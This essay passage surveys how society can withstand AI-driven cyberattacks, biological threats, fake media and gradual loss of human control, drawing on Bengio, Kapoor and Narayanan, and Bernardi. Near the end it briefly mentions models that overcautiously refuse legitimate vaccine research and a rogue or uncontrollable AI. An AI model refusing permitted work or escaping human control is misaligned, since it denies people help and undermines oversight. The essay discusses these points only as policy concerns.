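Software gives the best evidence that defenders can benefit from powerful tools. Kapoor and Narayanan point out that automatic bug-finding programs have outperformed people for years, and anyone can download them. These programs have mostly helped defenders, who know their own systems better and can test them before release. AI continues the trend. Bengio and colleagues cite Google's Big Sleep, an AI agent that looks for unknown flaws and reportedly stopped attackers from exploiting one in 2025.

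Finding a flaw is only half of the job, because somebody also has to install the repair. Suppose defenders get a new bug-finding model m months before attackers, and each month a share f of the remaining vulnerable hospitals fix the problem. The share still exposed when the attackers catch up is

(1 − f)^m

If 10% of the hospitals still exposed are repaired each month, 66% remain exposed at the end of a four-month head start. Doubling the head start would lower this to 43%, and doubling the repair rate to 41%. The two are about equally useful, but the head start depends on whether rival developers release similar models, whereas a health ministry can pay for more technicians.

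Defences are therefore likely to keep pace at a large technology company but not at a village school. Kapoor and Narayanan accept that schools, hospitals, power grids and small government agencies will be at real risk, and that the transition won't be smooth by default. They recall that 15-year-olds brought down major websites in the early years of the internet.

Biology looks worse for defenders. Bengio and colleagues cite a study suggesting that attackers already have the advantage and that AI may increase it. Defenders can't protect millions of people overnight the way a software company can patch millions of computers. Kapoor and Narayanan reply that, without restricting AI, governments can make the materials and equipment needed for an attack harder to obtain. This is sensible, but many governments haven't done it.

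Defensive research can also help attackers, because a tool that finds flaws in a bank's software works equally well for the bank and for a thief. Developers could give defenders access first, as some already do. They should also make sure safeguards don't lock out the victims of an attack, as happened to Hugging Face.

### Will people still direct their institutions?

Recovery plans assume that people can take over when AI fails, but gradual disempowerment could leave them unable to. Bernardi and colleagues warn that AI's decisions may become so hard to follow that only another AI system can audit them.

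Narayanan and Kapoor expect human control to remain central because laws, financial controls and professional rules already constrain important decisions. A bank that buys new software must still follow lending rules. But requiring a person to approve each decision achieves little if that person has 20 seconds to do it, as Israeli officers reportedly did when reviewing targets.

There is also some evidence that people who rely on AI lose the skills they would need if it failed. In a 2025 study in *The Lancet Gastroenterology & Hepatology*, Budzyń and colleagues studied doctors in Poland who had started using AI to spot growths during colonoscopies. When working without AI, the doctors found at least one precancerous growth in 22% of patients, compared with 28% before AI was introduced. The study was observational, so other changes may explain part of the drop. If the effect is real, a hospital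 whose AI failed would find fewer growths than if it had never used AI.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest that regulators limit automation in the most important jobs until AI has proved trustworthy, much as drug regulators require trials before approving a drug. If an AI executive did serious harm, an agency could remove it, as competition authorities break up monopolies. This could plausibly work for one company, but it would be much harder if thousands of companies had AI executives and the agency itself relied on AI to investigate them.

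### Avoiding, defending and remedying

Bernardi and colleagues sort protective measures by whether they act before a harmful use of AI, between the use and the first harm, or after that harm. Suppose someone plans to release a fake recording of a candidate two days before an election.

- **Avoidance** makes the attempt less likely. The government can make election interference a crime, and social media companies can require evidence that an account belongs to a person.
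- **Defence** stops the recording from misleading voters. Phones and cameras can attach proof of where real recordings came from, companies can label fakes, and public campaigns can teach people to be suspicious.
- **Remedy** limits the damage once voters have believed it. Officials can investigate openly and, in an extreme case, hold the election again.

Romania used the last of these remedies in December 2024, when its constitutional court annulled the first round of a presidential election after intelligence agencies reported a covert online campaign for the leading candidate. The country voted again in May 2025 and elected a president by a majority. But it had to wait five months, many people considered the annulment an attack on democracy, and critics disputed the evidence. Annulment is too severe to be the usual response to fake recordings, so most of the protection has to come earlier.

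The same measures look much less adequate if AI makes the decisions itself. Avoidance and defence could still help, but a remedy would require people to still have enough power to remove the AI. Bernardi and colleagues acknowledge that some harm could become permanent if it goes unchecked even briefly.

### How well do the measures work?

Nobody has tested most of these measures against advanced AI. Bengio and colleagues give examples of measures against biological attacks, cyberattacks and fake media, but the examples come from earlier dangers that didn't involve AI. They conclude that there is little concrete evidence of how well the measures would work against AI.

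**Screening DNA orders** is the most direct defence against someone who uses AI to design a virus. Companies that make synthetic DNA compare each order with a list of dangerous sequences and check who the customer is. But screening is often voluntary or easy to avoid. In 2023, with the FBI's approval, a team led by the MIT biologist Kevin Esvelt ordered disguised fragments of the 1918 influenza virus from 38 suppliers, and 36 sent them.

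AI can also help an attacker disguise an order. In 2025 Microsoft researchers reported in *Science* that they had used AI to redesign dangerous proteins, and that many of the new versions got past screening software. The updated software caught about 97% of the versions most likely to work. This is how the cycle of finding and fixing weaknesses should work, but the researchers tested the designs only on computers, and an attacker needs just one supplier that doesn't screen.

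**Incident response** has a longer record, because companies and governments deal with cyberattacks every day. Hugging Face's quick recovery suggests that the usual methods also work against AI agents. But these methods only help once someone notices the attack. Detection deserves at least as much money as repair, since the Medicare breach went unnoticed for weeks.

Different sectors also have to recover together. Bengio and colleagues give the example of Hurricane Sandy, which hit New York in 2012. The airports reopened fairly quickly, but flights were still late because damaged roads and railways kept staff from getting to work. A drill that tested only the airports wouldn't have revealed this problem.

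**Backups that work without AI** are the simplest measure. A hospital, for example, can keep a copy of its records on disks disconnected from any network and have staff practise using paper forms. In 2017 a Russian cyberattack on Ukraine spread to the shipping company Maersk and wiped nearly all of the servers that controlled access to its network. Maersk recovered partly because a power cut in Ghana happened to disconnect one server before the attack reached it.

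Stored data is much easier to preserve than skill. The colonoscopy study suggests that doctors may need regular practice without AI, which takes time and could mean slightly worse care on those days. Airlines already accept a similar tradeoff by making pilots practise for autopilot failures. Hospitals and grid operators could do the same, starting with the tasks that can't wait until the AI is working again.

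Too little money is going into resilience. According to Bengio and colleagues, OpenAI has committed $50 million to AI literacy, community projects and economic opportunity, and Anthropic has committed $10 million to research on AI's economic effects. Together, these commitments equal less than 0.2% of the $33.9 billion that private investors put into generative AI in 2024. The OpenAI Foundation has pledged $25 billion, but AI resilience is only one of several causes that money will support. Britain's AI Security Institute has offered up to £4 million in grants.

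Each company has an incentive to underinvest in resilience because it pays for a safer society while everyone else gets most of the benefit. Governments exist partly to solve this problem, but Kapoor and Narayanan call the American government's record on resilience underwhelming. They blame accumulated vetoes and procedures that make ordinary policy hard to carry out. They are less confident in their essay than Narayanan is in his World Bank conference slides, also called *AI as Normal Technology*, where he describes the world as "on track" to deal with catastrophic risks, with work still to do.

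Existing resilience is therefore probably enough for rich, well-governed countries to get through AI accidents and attacks like those of 2026, and perhaps much larger ones. It isn't enough for a deliberate pandemic or a coordinated attack on several essential services, though the missing measures are mostly affordable and well understood. Only prevention would protect society from a superintelligence that people can't control.

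### Would surviving the shocks secure a good future?

Resilience mainly preserves what a society already has. Narayanan and Kapoor borrow a definition from the legal scholars Gary Marchant and Yvonne Stevens, in which a resilient system can experience shocks while "retaining essentially the same function". An unequal country could survive every crisis and remain just as unequal. The value of the future may depend on both surviving and flourishing, and resilience mostly helps with surviving.

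Resilience can still make some of the good outcomes easier to reach. Bernardi and colleagues point out that a model that refuses to discuss dangerous viruses may also refuse to help a student or a vaccine researcher. If suppliers screened every DNA order reliably, developers could let their models answer more of these questions. Similarly, hospitals that recover quickly from mistakes can try new AI tools sooner.

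Avoiding disasters also protects AI's benefits from a public backlash. Narayanan and Kapoor give the example of nuclear power, whose safety problems turned people against it in many countries and severely limited its use. An AI accident that killed a few thousand people wouldn't threaten civilisation, but it might lead governments to ban medical AI systems that would have saved many more.

Some protective measures could make the future worse. A government that can shut down every data centre within an hour could use that power to stop a rogue AI agent or to silence its own opponents. The result depends on who holds the power and whether anyone can remove them.

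A good future also needs decisions that emergency plans don't cover, such as how to share the wealth from AI and what rights digital minds should have. Narayanan and Kapoor want stronger safety nets and suggest taxing AI companies to support journalism and the arts. Forethought's *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* argues that some of the necessary agreements are possible only in advance. Countries have reason to promise to share power while they don't know who will lead in AI, but the winner will have much less reason to. Forethought also wants data centres and chip production spread across democratic countries, so that nobody can easily gain control of them all.

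Survival can lead to something better, as it did in Britain after the Second World War, but it isn't enough by itself. Creating the National Health Service also took a plan for social insurance in 1942, an election in 1945 and a new law in 1946. The voters who demanded it were also soldiers and workers the state had just depended on. If AI took over most of that work, people might have much less bargaining power after a crisis than before it.
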